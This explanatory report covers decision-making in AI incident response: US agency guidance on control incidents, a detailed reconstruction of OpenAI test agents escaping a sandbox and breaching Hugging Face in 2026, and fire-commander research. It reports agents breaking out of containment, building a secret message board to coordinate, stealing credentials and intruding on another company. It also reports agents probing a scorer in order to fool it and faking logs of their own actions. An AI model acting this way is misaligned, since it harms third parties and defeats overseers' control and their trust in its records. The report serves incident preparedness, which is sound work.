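# Decision-making under uncertainty in AI incidents and crises

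## What does a crisis team have to decide when an AI system misbehaves?

AI incident response is the work an organisation does when one of its AI systems causes harm or breaks a limit set for it. Somebody has to notice the event, limit the damage, find out why it happened and decide when the system can run again. An incident commander usually leads the response, putting together what the specialists report and making the decisions. Commanders usually have to decide before they have all the information, and some of the information they do have turns out to be wrong.

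Incident response comes out of computer security. In November 1988 the Morris worm, a program that spread from machine to machine, took a large share of the early Internet offline, and Carnegie Mellon University set up a response centre afterwards. *We're Still Running 1990 Incident Response in a 2026 World* (Trent, 2026) traces today's response plans to that period. The people who wrote them assumed that incidents would be fairly rare and narrow, and that a human would take every step, from reading the alert and judging how far the trouble reached to isolating the machine and restoring it from a backup.

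AI agents make those assumptions less reliable. An agent is an AI model connected to software tools so that it can run programs, browse websites or send messages in pursuit of a goal. According to *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026), OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all disclosed in the summer of 2026 that models had escaped test environments and broken into the systems of real organisations. One case was the July intrusion at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Many researchers at the four companies think that hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the same months.

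### Incidents, near-misses, emergencies and crises

"AI incident" has no settled definition. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) lists inconsistent definitions first among its findings. In its broad sense, the term covers any harm or broken limit, from a chatbot that encourages a user's delusions to an agent that breaks into another company.

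A narrower term matters more for what follows. It comes from *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, guidance issued in October 2026 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA), and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The agencies write "super intelligence", or SI, where most people write AI. The US government currently prefers that term, but the definitions don't require a system to be smarter than people.

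The agencies define a control incident as an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures their operator has imposed to limit the scope of the task or maintain human oversight. These limits can be implicit. An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. An agent that obeys a malicious command hidden in a web page (a prompt injection) is acting on instructions, so the agencies would not treat that action as the primary cause of a control incident. Control incidents can happen during development, testing or ordinary use, and they need not affect anyone outside the company. The NSA (2026) press release uses looser wording, describing control incidents as having "real-world impacts". A responder who had read only the press release might dismiss an event that stayed inside the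 company's network, although the full definition would include it.

A control near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case that illustrates the definition. Anthropic was testing a model on a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted that instead. It did this 20 times in May and August 2026, each time with an incomplete visa application. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised.

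That last detail explains why the agencies needed a new category. US guidance already defined a cybersecurity incident as one in which something threatens the secrecy, accuracy or availability of a computer system or the information on it. In a control incident, the AI system is the source of the threat. An agent that breaks into somebody else's computers causes both kinds of incident. But an agent might instead move machinery, spend money or write to strangers without permission, and a security team looking for a compromised computer would find none. Responders to a break-in look for an outsider, whereas responders to a control incident have to investigate the company's own product, which is quite possibly using access that the company gave it.

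At a NIST workshop in May, Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, had drawn a similar distinction between AI as the object of an attack and AI as the subject that causes harm. Their "subject" category is much wider, because it includes both people misusing a model and models malfunctioning. Such categories can overlap in practice. McGregor, in a presentation on the AI Incident Database, separates accidents, security incidents and misuse, but points out that misuse becomes a security incident whenever the model was supposed to refuse the request.

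The agencies do not define "emergency" or "crisis" alongside these terms, and people use both words loosely. An emergency is, roughly, an incident in which harm is under way or close enough that delay is itself harmful. It becomes a crisis when the decisions involve the whole company, other companies or governments, and so go beyond what the response team and its plans can handle. The most serious possibility that planners discuss is loss of control, in which an AI system operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is hard or impossible. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for potentially catastrophic failures of human oversight over an autonomous, general-purpose AI. Nobody has settled who would declare a loss of control. In *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI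 governance*, a humanitarian responder asks who decides that an AI incident has become an international emergency.

### Five decisions

Most incidents force the same five choices on the people in charge:

1. Is this an incident?
2. Should we contain it?
3. Who must know?
4. What is the cause?
5. When may we resume?

No commander takes charge and no response begins until somebody answers yes to the first question. The word "significant" in the agencies' definition leaves a good deal to judgement. The agencies ask companies to set indicators, criteria and severity scores in advance, but they also list severity scoring among the areas that need future work, so a team in late 2026 has to supply its own scale.

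Containment means any step that limits what the system can do, from cutting its network access to shutting it down. Saul (2026), who manages the Amazon Web Services team that responds to customers' incidents, advises building a decision tree for containment before an incident occurs. It should cover what the team can isolate without breaking the live service, and what could happen if the team does nothing. Inaction is easy to overlook, but leaving a system running during an investigation is also a decision, and it can do more damage than containment.

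A crisis team has to decide who must know about the problem, both inside the company (managers with the power to stop the system) and outside it (affected parties, government and the public). Internal and external notification each have their own thresholds and duties. Their timing can conflict, since managers need a rough warning at once, while outsiders may act on whatever the company tells them.

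Teams often establish the cause last, although people ask about it first. A team can cut off an agent without knowing why it misbehaved, but it cannot restart the agent without knowing this, because the repair depends on the cause. Closing a gap in a firewall is a poor fix if the model will look for another gap, though it is enough if the gap was the whole problem. The agencies warn developers to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently. Johnson reports that they also want executives to be more personally involved in pausing and restarting projects, but only after being told the risks.

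These choices conflict. Shutting an agent down may erase the working memory needed to explain its behaviour, but keeping it running while the team gathers evidence gives it more time to do damage.

### Five unknowns

A commander may lack five different kinds of knowledge, and learning one thing can leave the rest as dark as before.

The team has to decide what is happening. Suppose a log records that an agent filled in a form and submitted it, as its task required. A reader could tell only from the web address whether the form was the practice copy or the State Department's.

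The team has to decide why the system is misbehaving. If an agent has contacted an outside server, an engineer may have left the connection open by mistake (misconfiguration), a user may have told the agent to do it (misuse), an outside attacker may have planted the instruction, or the model may have taken the step on its own in pursuit of its task. All four could produce nearly the same log entry, and they can also combine. The agencies count an agent that exploits a human configuration error as a possible control incident, so finding such an error does not rule out the model's own behavior as a cause.

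A crisis team has to judge how far the misbehavior has spread. One stray visa application would look like a fluke, but there were 20, months apart, and a team that had seen only the first could not have told whether it was one.

If an agent has found a password but has not used it, the team has to decide whether to interrupt a long and costly run over something that may never happen.

The team has to judge what its own action will do. Suppose the agent shares an access key with the company's payment system. Revoking the key will stop customers from paying, but it won't stop the agent if the agent has a second key that nobody knows about.

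### How this differs from a fire or a reactor fault

Fire commanders and reactor operators already face most of these problems. They have to act on partial information before anyone has found the cause, and their own measures can backfire. Opening a door, for example, can feed a fire with air. Stopping the process doesn't end the trouble either. A reactor's fuel keeps giving off heat after shutdown, and switching off an AI agent doesn't recall the messages it has already sent.

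An AI incident may move faster than a crisis team can respond, or it may be over long before anyone notices it. The FBI's *Decide Before the Warning Arrives* gives figures for human intruders who use automated tools. One security firm found that in 2025 criminals took an average of 29 minutes to move beyond the first system they reached. In the fastest quarter of the intrusions that another firm investigated, data theft came within 72 minutes. An AI agent acting without a human has no obvious reason to be slower. But some of the AI incidents of 2026 were slow to surface. Hoefer recounts that in July an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. The company detected it in late September and told the department in early October. When an incident is already over, the team may have nothing left to stop, but it still has to find out how many others there were.

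Unlike a fire, a misbehaving model may be active in several unconnected places. A company can run the same model in many sessions at once, and several agents may work together under software that coordinates them. If the team isolates one machine, it still can't tell whether the incident is contained until it knows what the other copies are doing. If the fault lies in the model, every copy has it. The agencies tell developers to pay particular attention to channels through which an agent could copy model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because the local off switch can't stop a copy running elsewhere.

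AI responders mostly rely on logs, the records that software keeps of commands, messages and connections, whereas firefighters can see smoke and reactor operators have instruments that measure physical things such as pressure and temperature. Some of these records are short-lived. Hengesbaugh (2026), in *Thought for the week*, lists prompts, outputs, session context, agent memory and tool-use history among the evidence a team can lose if it has not planned to save it. The records that survive can be far too long to read. Chris Painter, president of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, told Congress in October 2026 that companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor their models in testing because of the volume of data. The agencies caution against relying on AI monitors alone.

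The hardest difference to plan for is that the system under investigation may be able to affect the evidence. Unlike a fire, which can only destroy evidence, an agent with access to the right files could delete records, alter them, or leave notes for other agents. It could also erase evidence without trying to hide anything, for example by deleting a relevant temporary file during routine cleanup. This is why the agencies ask for tamper-resistant logs and for checks on the monitors themselves.

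Crisis teams also have few precedents to draw on. Fire services have generations of cases, while most public accounts of agents escaping their operators' limits date from 2026. Hengesbaugh, a lawyer who advises companies on data and cyber incidents, thinks few organisations have updated their plans for AI, and recommends adding a procedure to the existing plan while keeping the same leaders and lines of communication. Trent thinks the existing plan is the problem. Both can be right, because a company has good reason to keep a chain of command that people have practised, but much less reason to keep a step that assumes a human will read the alert before anything else happens.

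### The ten practices

The agencies sort their advice into five stages. The right-hand column below matches each stage to the decisions it mainly serves.

| Stage | Key practices | Decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls. 2. Build organisational and staff readiness. | All five |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity. 4. Validate and secure the monitors. | Is this an incident? |
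| Respond | 5. Collect, retain and analyse evidence. 6. Mitigate and shut down undesired activity. | Should we contain it? What is the cause? |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before resuming. | When may we resume? |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties. 9. Notify government. 10. Share information publicly. | Who must know? |

NIST, NSA and CISA want companies to consult the numbered practices continuously rather than work through them in order, so a team can shut something down before it finishes collecting evidence.

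Much of the preparation involves making decisions early, while there is time to think. Companies should write a control policy that sets out the intended response to defined scenarios, enforce it automatically, and build the means to block or terminate an agent quickly. They should also run drills and open a channel for outsiders to report trouble, since the first person to notice may be someone outside the company who is affected by the agent's actions. The agencies favour single-use infrastructure, meaning machines that the company discards after one job. This makes it harder for an agent to persist, but investigators lose the evidence on the machine unless somebody has copied the logs elsewhere.

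All ten practices are voluntary. The agencies wrote them mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, but add that they may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. A White House task force has separately told developers to disclose incidents immediately, but a duty to report does not give anyone the ability to respond. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists confusing the two as a common pitfall in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). The Future Society had already concluded that response capacity "exists on paper only". NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin from early November, still lists evidence collection and the division of duties among a model's developer, the company that deploys it and its users as future work.

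## What did responders know and decide in the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. Staff there found an automated attacker in their systems but didn't know whose it was. OpenAI's staff had noticed their own agents behaving oddly several times since May, but they didn't connect this with Hugging Face until July 20.

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards so that the test would show the models' full ability. It ran the test in a sandbox, a computing environment without direct access to the internet. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public, and an in-house research model trained to be very persistent. The agents exploited flaws in Artifactory, a service that supplied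 them with software packages, to reach the internet and then Hugging Face. They also left notes for each other in Artifactory, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another.

Most of the public evidence about OpenAI's decisions comes from the technical report it published on August 26. On the same day, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) described what the agents had done, which provides a check on that part of OpenAI's account. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, but OpenAI could redact non-public information. The agreed scope also left out how the company had investigated and responded, so their work doesn't check OpenAI's account of its own staff.

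| Date (2026) | What the agents were doing | What people saw and did |
|---|---|---|
| May 26 | Reaching the internet through Artifactory | An OpenAI team saw the message board and some forbidden internet access |
| June 26–27 | Taking administrator rights over Artifactory | On-call staff traced an alert to the test and advised that it need not stop |
| July 4–7 | Overloading Artifactory until it failed | OpenAI found the compromise, rebuilt the service and resumed testing |
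| July 8–10 | Regaining internet access and finding Hugging Face users' access keys | OpenAI recorded no response |
| July 11–13 | Breaking into Hugging Face's production systems | Hugging Face detected the intruder and cut it off |
| July 16–17 | No longer inside Hugging Face | Hugging Face disclosed the attack; OpenAI asked whether its own data was affected |
| July 19 | Breaking further into OpenAI's systems | OpenAI investigated an alert and began stopping the test |
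| July 20–21 | Losing their access | The companies discovered the connection, and OpenAI disclosed it |

### OpenAI's early warnings

The message board began in May, during training. Some agents couldn't complete their tasks because a file was missing, and one left a note in Artifactory asking other agents for it. Others found the note and added their own. Around May 26, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the board, and also saw agents reaching the internet against the rules of their task.

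OpenAI doesn't name the team or say what the team concluded, whom it told or whether it considered stopping anything. The board stayed up. According to Willison's (2026) *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, a reconstruction based on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, the company then began training the persistent model on June 11. That model had access to Artifactory and to the messages that earlier models had left there.

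The second warning came on June 27, when a monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to find out which ones respond. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run and worked out that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. This was a good situation assessment (an account of what is happening, why, and what comes next), as far as it went. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run.

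OpenAI gives no reasons for this advice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the company's report contains essentially no employee reasoning, and that omission matters most here. ExploitGym asks agents to attack software, so staff may have found a port sweep from that test less alarming than the same sweep from a payroll server. They may also have believed that the sandbox still kept the agents off the internet. They did not establish how much control the agents had over Artifactory, where the agents had become administrators the evening before.

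Late on July 4, the agents' heavy traffic knocked Artifactory offline. Responders investigating the next day found an unauthorised user account, along with altered settings and new scripts that could run commands. They concluded that somebody or something had administrator-level control. They took the service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt version was running by 01:16 UTC on July 6, about five and a half hours after they opened a security incident. OpenAI also blocked the flaw the agents had used and reported it to JFrog, which makes Artifactory.

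Testing resumed on July 7. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know at that point that the message board existed or understand why communication between agents mattered. But OpenAI's responders had identified the board on June 27, and another team had seen it in May.

OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that the rebuild had erased the old messages. The rebuild didn't change what the agents were trying to do. They were back on the internet shortly after midnight on July 8, about three hours after the start of the first run that Wijk and colleagues later examined. By the end of that day they had a new message board. Roughly 1,200 agents eventually used it, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

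### Hugging Face and the unknown attacker

Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of the attack, which covers about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, 44% of the activity fell on Saturday, July 11.

Several of Hugging Face's security tools picked up signs of the intrusion, but noze recounts that nobody raised their priority enough or connected them while the attack was running. Rob T. Lee, writing for SANS, a security training organisation, adds that each early probe was too weak on its own to meet the thresholds for escalating a warning to people with more authority. Hugging Face's software for sorting security alerts, which used language models, eventually connected the signals. Staff cut off the intruder's network access on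 July 13.

Hugging Face responded before it knew who was behind the intrusion. It closed the entry points, rebuilt compromised machines and replaced the credentials that the attacker had touched, then began replacing others as a precaution (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). Booth (2026) notes in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that the company also reported the intrusion to police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible.

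To find out what the attacker had done, Hugging Face needed to read a log of more than 17,000 events. It first tried leading commercial models, which run on their providers' servers. The models refused because the work involved submitting real attack commands, and the providers' safety filters couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run) from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. Hugging Face reports that this let it do in hours what would usually take days, and that no stolen credentials left its systems during the analysis. It now advises others to have such a model tested and ready before an incident.

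The log was also hard to trust. It contained long monologues by the agents and test code that looked like rootkits, programs that hide an intruder on a machine. Hugging Face first wrote of separating real damage from "decoy activity", which suggests an attacker trying to mislead, but Lee thinks the agents fabricated this material without meaning to. The team couldn't tell the harmless code from the real thing, so it rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. This took a lot of work, but it meant the team didn't have to get thousands of individual judgements right.

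On July 16, Hugging Face publicly reported that an attacker had accessed some internal datasets and credentials, and said it was still checking whether the attacker had reached any customer or partner data. It was confident that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack, but it did not know which model the system used. It suggested either a jailbroken commercial model or an open-weight model without restrictions. Both suggestions were wrong, because the attack came from a test that OpenAI was running and had lost track of.

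*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, by Dubach, traces how the account then changed. The July 27 reconstruction added the detailed timeline and identified the customer content involved as five datasets that appeared to hold material for ExploitGym and a related test. On July 30, Hugging Face corrected its account of the role other organisations' systems played. Dubach considers the first notice appropriately uncertain given what the company knew on July 16, and that seems right.

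### How the two investigations met

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on July 17, the day after the disclosure, to find out whether the attacker had reached any of OpenAI's data.

At 12:03 UTC on July 19, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity connected with Artifactory. Nobody yet saw a link to Hugging Face. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and began stopping the runs at 17:37. During those five and a half hours, the agents took control of a machine that Artifactory ran on and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors.

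In the first hours of July 20, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that they had used for messages. That day the responders also found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because its attacker had stolen them. Its own investigation had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server. OpenAI's account doesn't record when Hugging Face found that name or what its staff made of it, but the name might have pointed them to OpenAI sooner.

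OpenAI blocked the test completely on July 20 and disclosed its role the next day. Staff reported by July 23 that they had shut down all work involving the research model's family, but they then found another saved version and shut it down on July 29.

The explanation kept changing too. In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) called the research model "pre-release", but a week later the company said it had never intended to release the model. Both companies initially thought that the agents had broken in to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted clues about how the test's scorer worked, so that they could fool it. This conclusion calls for some caution because the investigators had so much data that they had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, and could not rule out that it had misled them. They also found at least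 96 transcripts in which agents had faked the record of some of their own actions, though the fakes they spotted were small and obvious experiments.

### Hindsight bias and outcome bias

Anyone who reads these events in order knows how they end, and this distorts judgement in two ways.

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more predictable than it was after learning that it happened. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in 1975 by giving people an account of a nineteenth-century war between British and Gurkha forces. Those who also read a supposed outcome judged it more likely than those who read none. The effect persisted even when he asked them to answer as though they didn't know the outcome.

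Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its result, even though chance can make a good decision turn out badly or a reckless one turn out well. In a 1988 study by Jonathan Baron and John Hershey, people read about a surgeon's decision to operate. The surgeon's reasons and the odds were always the same, but people rated the decision as worse if they read that the patient had died.

Readers have to ignore the middle column of the table above to correct for hindsight bias, because investigators worked out most of it later. They can correct for outcome bias by imagining that the same decision had ended harmlessly and asking whether it would still look bad.

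If a responder could have learned something important with a routine check, failing to check should be judged as part of the decision. When one team had a crucial fact and another made the choice, each person may have acted sensibly on what they knew, even though the company acted badly given what its staff collectively knew.

Hindsight can also merge separate events. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, summarises the report as showing that OpenAI saw models escaping in late May and let the evaluation run. The summary merges the May sighting with advice that on-call staff gave a month later. OpenAI's account does not show that the on-call staff in June knew what the other team had seen in May. If they didn't, their decision is easier to defend than the summary suggests.

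### Which decisions were poor at the time?

It would be unfair to blame the team in May for failing to foresee an attack on another company, because the agents were trying to finish ordinary tasks and a note asking for a missing file doesn't look dangerous. But the forbidden internet access meant that a barrier had failed. The team should have told whoever was responsible for the barrier, and perhaps it did. Either way, the leaders who handled the July compromise didn't know about the message board, so the company handled the sighting poorly. The published evidence doesn't show whether the team did too.

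The June 27 advice was poor, though not absurd. OpenAI had turned off safeguards on the assumption that the sandbox would contain the agents. The responders had just found agents moving through the network and communicating across runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate. Their discovery removed the main reason to think the test was safe, and would have done so even if the agents had run out of time that weekend and never touched Hugging Face.

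The best defence of the on-call staff is that they may have already investigated many similar alerts and found them harmless, though OpenAI hasn't published how many. A port sweep during a hacking test may have been routine. How long staff should wait before pausing a run depends on how disruptive a pause would be and how likely a real emergency is, so perhaps they could have let the run continue for an hour while somebody checked who had administrator rights on Artifactory. Leaving the message board open and the leaders uninformed for another week is much harder to defend.

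OpenAI handled the July 5 shutdown well, even though the agents later broke into the rebuilt service. The responders contained the compromise on the day they found it, kept the evidence and promptly told the software's maker.

The July 7 restart was the worst decision in the case, even judged only by what OpenAI knew at the time. OpenAI didn't yet know about the message board, but it knew that its test environment had produced an administrator-level takeover of a server, including a lasting account. The repairs would have been sensible after a break-in by a human, because fixing the hole would keep the intruder out. But this break-in came from the test itself, which OpenAI then restarted.

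Wijk and colleagues found that the new experiments launched at least tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets that let them run for days. OpenAI left Artifactory within their reach, although agents that had found one way through it might well find another, even if nobody could have known which flaw they would find next. A smaller restart under close watch would have tested the repair at much less risk.

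On July 17, OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. The question looks bad mostly in hindsight. OpenAI believed it had fixed its problem, and plenty of other people could have been running attack agents. Searching its own logs for traffic to Hugging Face would have taken little effort, but few companies would have thought to suspect themselves.

The delay on July 19 is harder to judge because OpenAI doesn't record when its responders linked the alert to ExploitGym. They may have spent the five and a half hours working out what was happening or how to stop it. The company has since begun building tools to halt tests quickly, which suggests that it didn't have a good way to do so then. Still, agents had seized the same service two weeks earlier, so it would have been better to pause the test first and investigate afterwards. OpenAI's new response rules tend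 to favor that order.

Outcome bias favours Hugging Face, because its detection was weaker than the mild result suggests. The agents were after material about a test and took little customer content, but they had administrator-level access to several groups of machines and could have done far more. Luck may also have helped. Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on July 12, probably because an outside process killed them. The attack was already fading when Hugging Face locked out the rest.

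Hugging Face's decisions after detection were good given the evidence it had. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) lists replacing credentials in bulk and reconstructing the timeline with AI among the steps that worked, though Lee co-wrote the document and Hugging Face's team reviewed it, so its assessment isn't independent. Even without that assessment, there was good reason to rebuild a third of the infrastructure, because the team couldn't distinguish junk from rootkits and one remaining rootkit could have let the attacker back in.

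Weekend staffing may also have affected some of the decisions, though the published accounts barely address this. June 27, July 4 and 5, July 11 and 12, and July 19 all fell on weekends. Hugging Face has changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. OpenAI now plans round-the-clock paging, but its report doesn't discuss whether thin staffing affected any of the decisions.

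### What the critics and OpenAI make of it

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* makes the plainest criticism, that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) recommends that companies define in advance when an agent's unexpected behaviour becomes an incident. Such a definition would have helped on June 27, when the responders had the facts but still had to decide whether they amounted to an incident. Schneier goes further and asks why nobody is prosecuting OpenAI, comparing the case with the Morris worm, another experiment that escaped.

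Marcus (2026) made a harsher charge in September. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* quotes a New York Times investigation, which reported that two employees had emailed top executives about poor monitoring of models during testing. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. Marcus thinks management should go. Warnings like these look better in hindsight, because people rarely count the ones that came to nothing. But the reported reply didn't address whether the employees were right, which would make it a bad answer even if nothing had gone wrong.

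OpenAI concedes that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. It says the agents' behaviour didn't fit neatly into its categories of safety or security incident, which fairly explains some of the confusion in May and June. OpenAI also calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be true, but it made the calculation after learning what to look for.

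Its broader explanation is less convincing. It attributes the incident to a rare and unexpected combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. But OpenAI had set the tasks and trained the models to persist, and the messages had been accumulating on its own server since May. When OpenAI wiped that server and ran the test again, the agents built a new message board within about a day.

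## How do experienced commanders choose under time pressure?

People who command emergencies rarely use the textbook method of listing the possible responses, deciding what matters, scoring each response and picking the one with the highest score. Psychologists call this method rational choice. OpenAI hasn't published how its on-call staff decided on June 27 that the hacking test didn't need to stop.

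The best-known account of what they do instead comes from the psychologist Gary Klein, who began studying American fire commanders in 1985. He expected them to compare at least a couple of options, but they told him they didn't make decisions at all. In *Naturalistic Decision Making and Wildland Firefighting* (Klein, 1995), he recalls asking one firefighter about his last fire. The man described parking the truck, getting out the hoses and going into the house. Klein asked why he hadn't fought the fire from outside, and the man said this would obviously have pushed the fire deeper into the building. He had taken account of the type of fire, the structure of the house and its distance from other buildings, but it had never occurred to him that he had a second option.

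### Recognition-primed decisions

In *Making Decisions in Natural Environments*, Klein (1997) describes what he calls a recognition-primed decision, in which the commander recognises a familiar type of situation and mentally tests the action that usually fits it. The commander matches cues, such as the colour of the smoke, to a type of fire known from experience. Recognising the type of fire gives the commander a sense of which cues to keep watching, what to expect next, what goal is realistic and what action is typical. The commander then imagines carrying out that action in this particular building, and orders it if no problem comes up. If there is a problem, the commander adjusts the plan, and if the problem can't be fixed, rejects the plan and tries the next most typical one. The commander stops at the first action that will work, which may not be the best.

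The model has three variants:

1. **Simple match.** The situation is familiar, the usual action is obvious and the commander takes it.
2. **Diagnosis.** The situation is unclear, or something violates an expectancy, so the commander has to work out what is going on, often by building a story that explains the cues.
3. **Mental simulation.** The commander understands the situation but needs to test the action before ordering it.

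*Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) describes an officer who led his crew into a burning house and sprayed what looked like the source of the fire. The water had less effect than he expected, and the house was getting very hot and very quiet. He didn't know why, but he ordered everybody out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The fire had been in the basement. The officer credited a sixth sense. The researchers thought he had noticed that the heat, the sound and the effect of the water didn't fit together as they normally do, which was enough to make him leave before he knew what was wrong.

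Another commander had to rescue a semi-conscious woman hanging from the supports of a highway sign. He pictured using the standard harness, which fastens from the front, and realised that turning her over would endanger her and his crew. He rejected a second device for the same reason, couldn't think of a simple way to adapt it, and then settled on a ladder belt, which buckles from behind. All this took him less than a minute. But ladder belts are sized for firefighters in thick coats, so the woman slipped through hers, luckily into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. The commander realised only afterwards that he could have tied a rope to her wrists. Taking the first workable option can mean missing a better one, though a longer search might have been worse for her.

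### What the interviews found

The model came from interviews with 26 officers about 32 difficult or unusual incidents. The officers had an average of 23 years' experience. They recounted each incident in full, and the interviewers then reconstructed a timeline and asked about every decision point, meaning a moment when the officer could have done something else. The interviewers found 156 decision points, and the officers had spent less than a minute on 132 of them.

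One fire, at an oil pumping station, should be treated separately from the rest. It burned for almost a week and was outside the local firefighters' experience, and at first nobody was clearly in command.

| How the commanders chose | Pumping station fire | All other incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised a familiar type of situation | 10 | 117 |
| Compared options | 8 | 10 |
| Had to invent an option | 4 | 7 |
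| Total decision points | 22 | 134 |

Overall, the commanders compared options at 18 of the 156 decision points, or under 12%. At the pumping station, they did so at more than a third of decision points. Klein and colleagues caution that these were mostly group discussions, so the commanders may have compared options as much because they were deciding in groups as because the fires were unfamiliar. Still, a company facing its first escaped agent is probably in a situation more like the pumping station than a house fire.

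How commanders choose also depends on the kind of decision. *Distributed Decision Making in Wildland Firefighting* (Taynor, Klein and Thordsen, 1990) studied 17 commanders running a huge forest fire operation. The commanders mostly relied on recognition when deciding how to fight the fire, but they weighed several options at once in most decisions about organisation and negotiation. Persuading a research team to pause an expensive run seems more like negotiating than like deciding how to fight a fire.

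Interviews after the event are an unreliable way to learn how people think. Memories fade, and people may not know why they did something, or may invent a sensible reason later. The researchers also had to infer many of the decision points. When an officer couldn't name any alternative, they asked what a foolish novice might have done, and sometimes they suggested options themselves. This makes the 12% figure less certain than it looks, because counting more moments as decisions lowers the share that are deliberate. The researchers also didn't formally check whether two people would classify the same decision in the same way. In their favour, they asked about deliberate comparison first and looked for other explanations only when they found no sign of it.

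Okoli, Watt and colleagues (2016), in *The role of expertise in dynamic risk assessment*, interviewed 16 commanders in Britain and Nigeria and also found that they relied mostly on pattern recognition. They defend interviewing commanders about past incidents, arguing that experienced officers don't easily forget the ones that tested them, even after ten years. That may be true, but officers can remember a fire vividly and still misremember how they reasoned.

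### What the helmet cameras found

Filming commanders at work is a better check. Cohen-Hatton, Butler and Honey (2015), in *An investigation of operational decision making in situ*, put cameras on the helmets of 23 commanders from six UK fire services and recorded 33 incidents. British guidance at the time assumed that a commander assesses the situation, makes a plan, then carries it out. Two of the researchers, both fire officers, sorted what the commanders said and did into those three activities. Within a day of each incident, the commander watched the footage and explained their thinking at the time.

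In 27 of the 33 incidents (82%), the commander went straight from the first assessment to action, with no visible planning in between. The pattern lasted beyond the opening minutes. In the first incident filmed for each commander, an average of 78% of all moves out of assessment led directly to action.

Time pressure made little difference. Commanders skipped the planning stage just as readily at low-risk incidents with plenty of time, such as making a storm-damaged roof safe. There were only 9 to 13 incidents of each type, so a modest difference could have gone unnoticed. But experienced people seem to normally act on recognition, whether or not they are in a hurry.

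The footage fits the simple match better than mental simulation. Cohen-Hatton and colleagues rarely saw commanders anticipate how a situation would develop or what an action would lead to. Klein's officers may have remembered more forethought than there had been, or the commanders in the British study may have imagined outcomes silently, which a camera can't record.

Neither study measured whether the decisions were good. The nearest thing to a test of quality is a chess experiment that Klein reports, in which 16 skilled players thought aloud about four difficult positions while researchers noted the first move each player mentioned. Grandmasters had judged only 20 of the 124 legal moves (about one in six) worth playing, but 41 of the players' 64 first ideas (about two in three) were among those 20. Skilled people's first ideas are therefore much better than random ones, though about a third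 of the players' were still poor. Chess players can also see the whole board, while commanders often have incomplete information.

### Decision inertia

Sometimes a commander recognises the situation but still can't choose. In the helmet-camera study, commanders who did make a plan were no more likely to carry it out next than to go back to assessing the scene, although those with more experience in their role were more likely to act.

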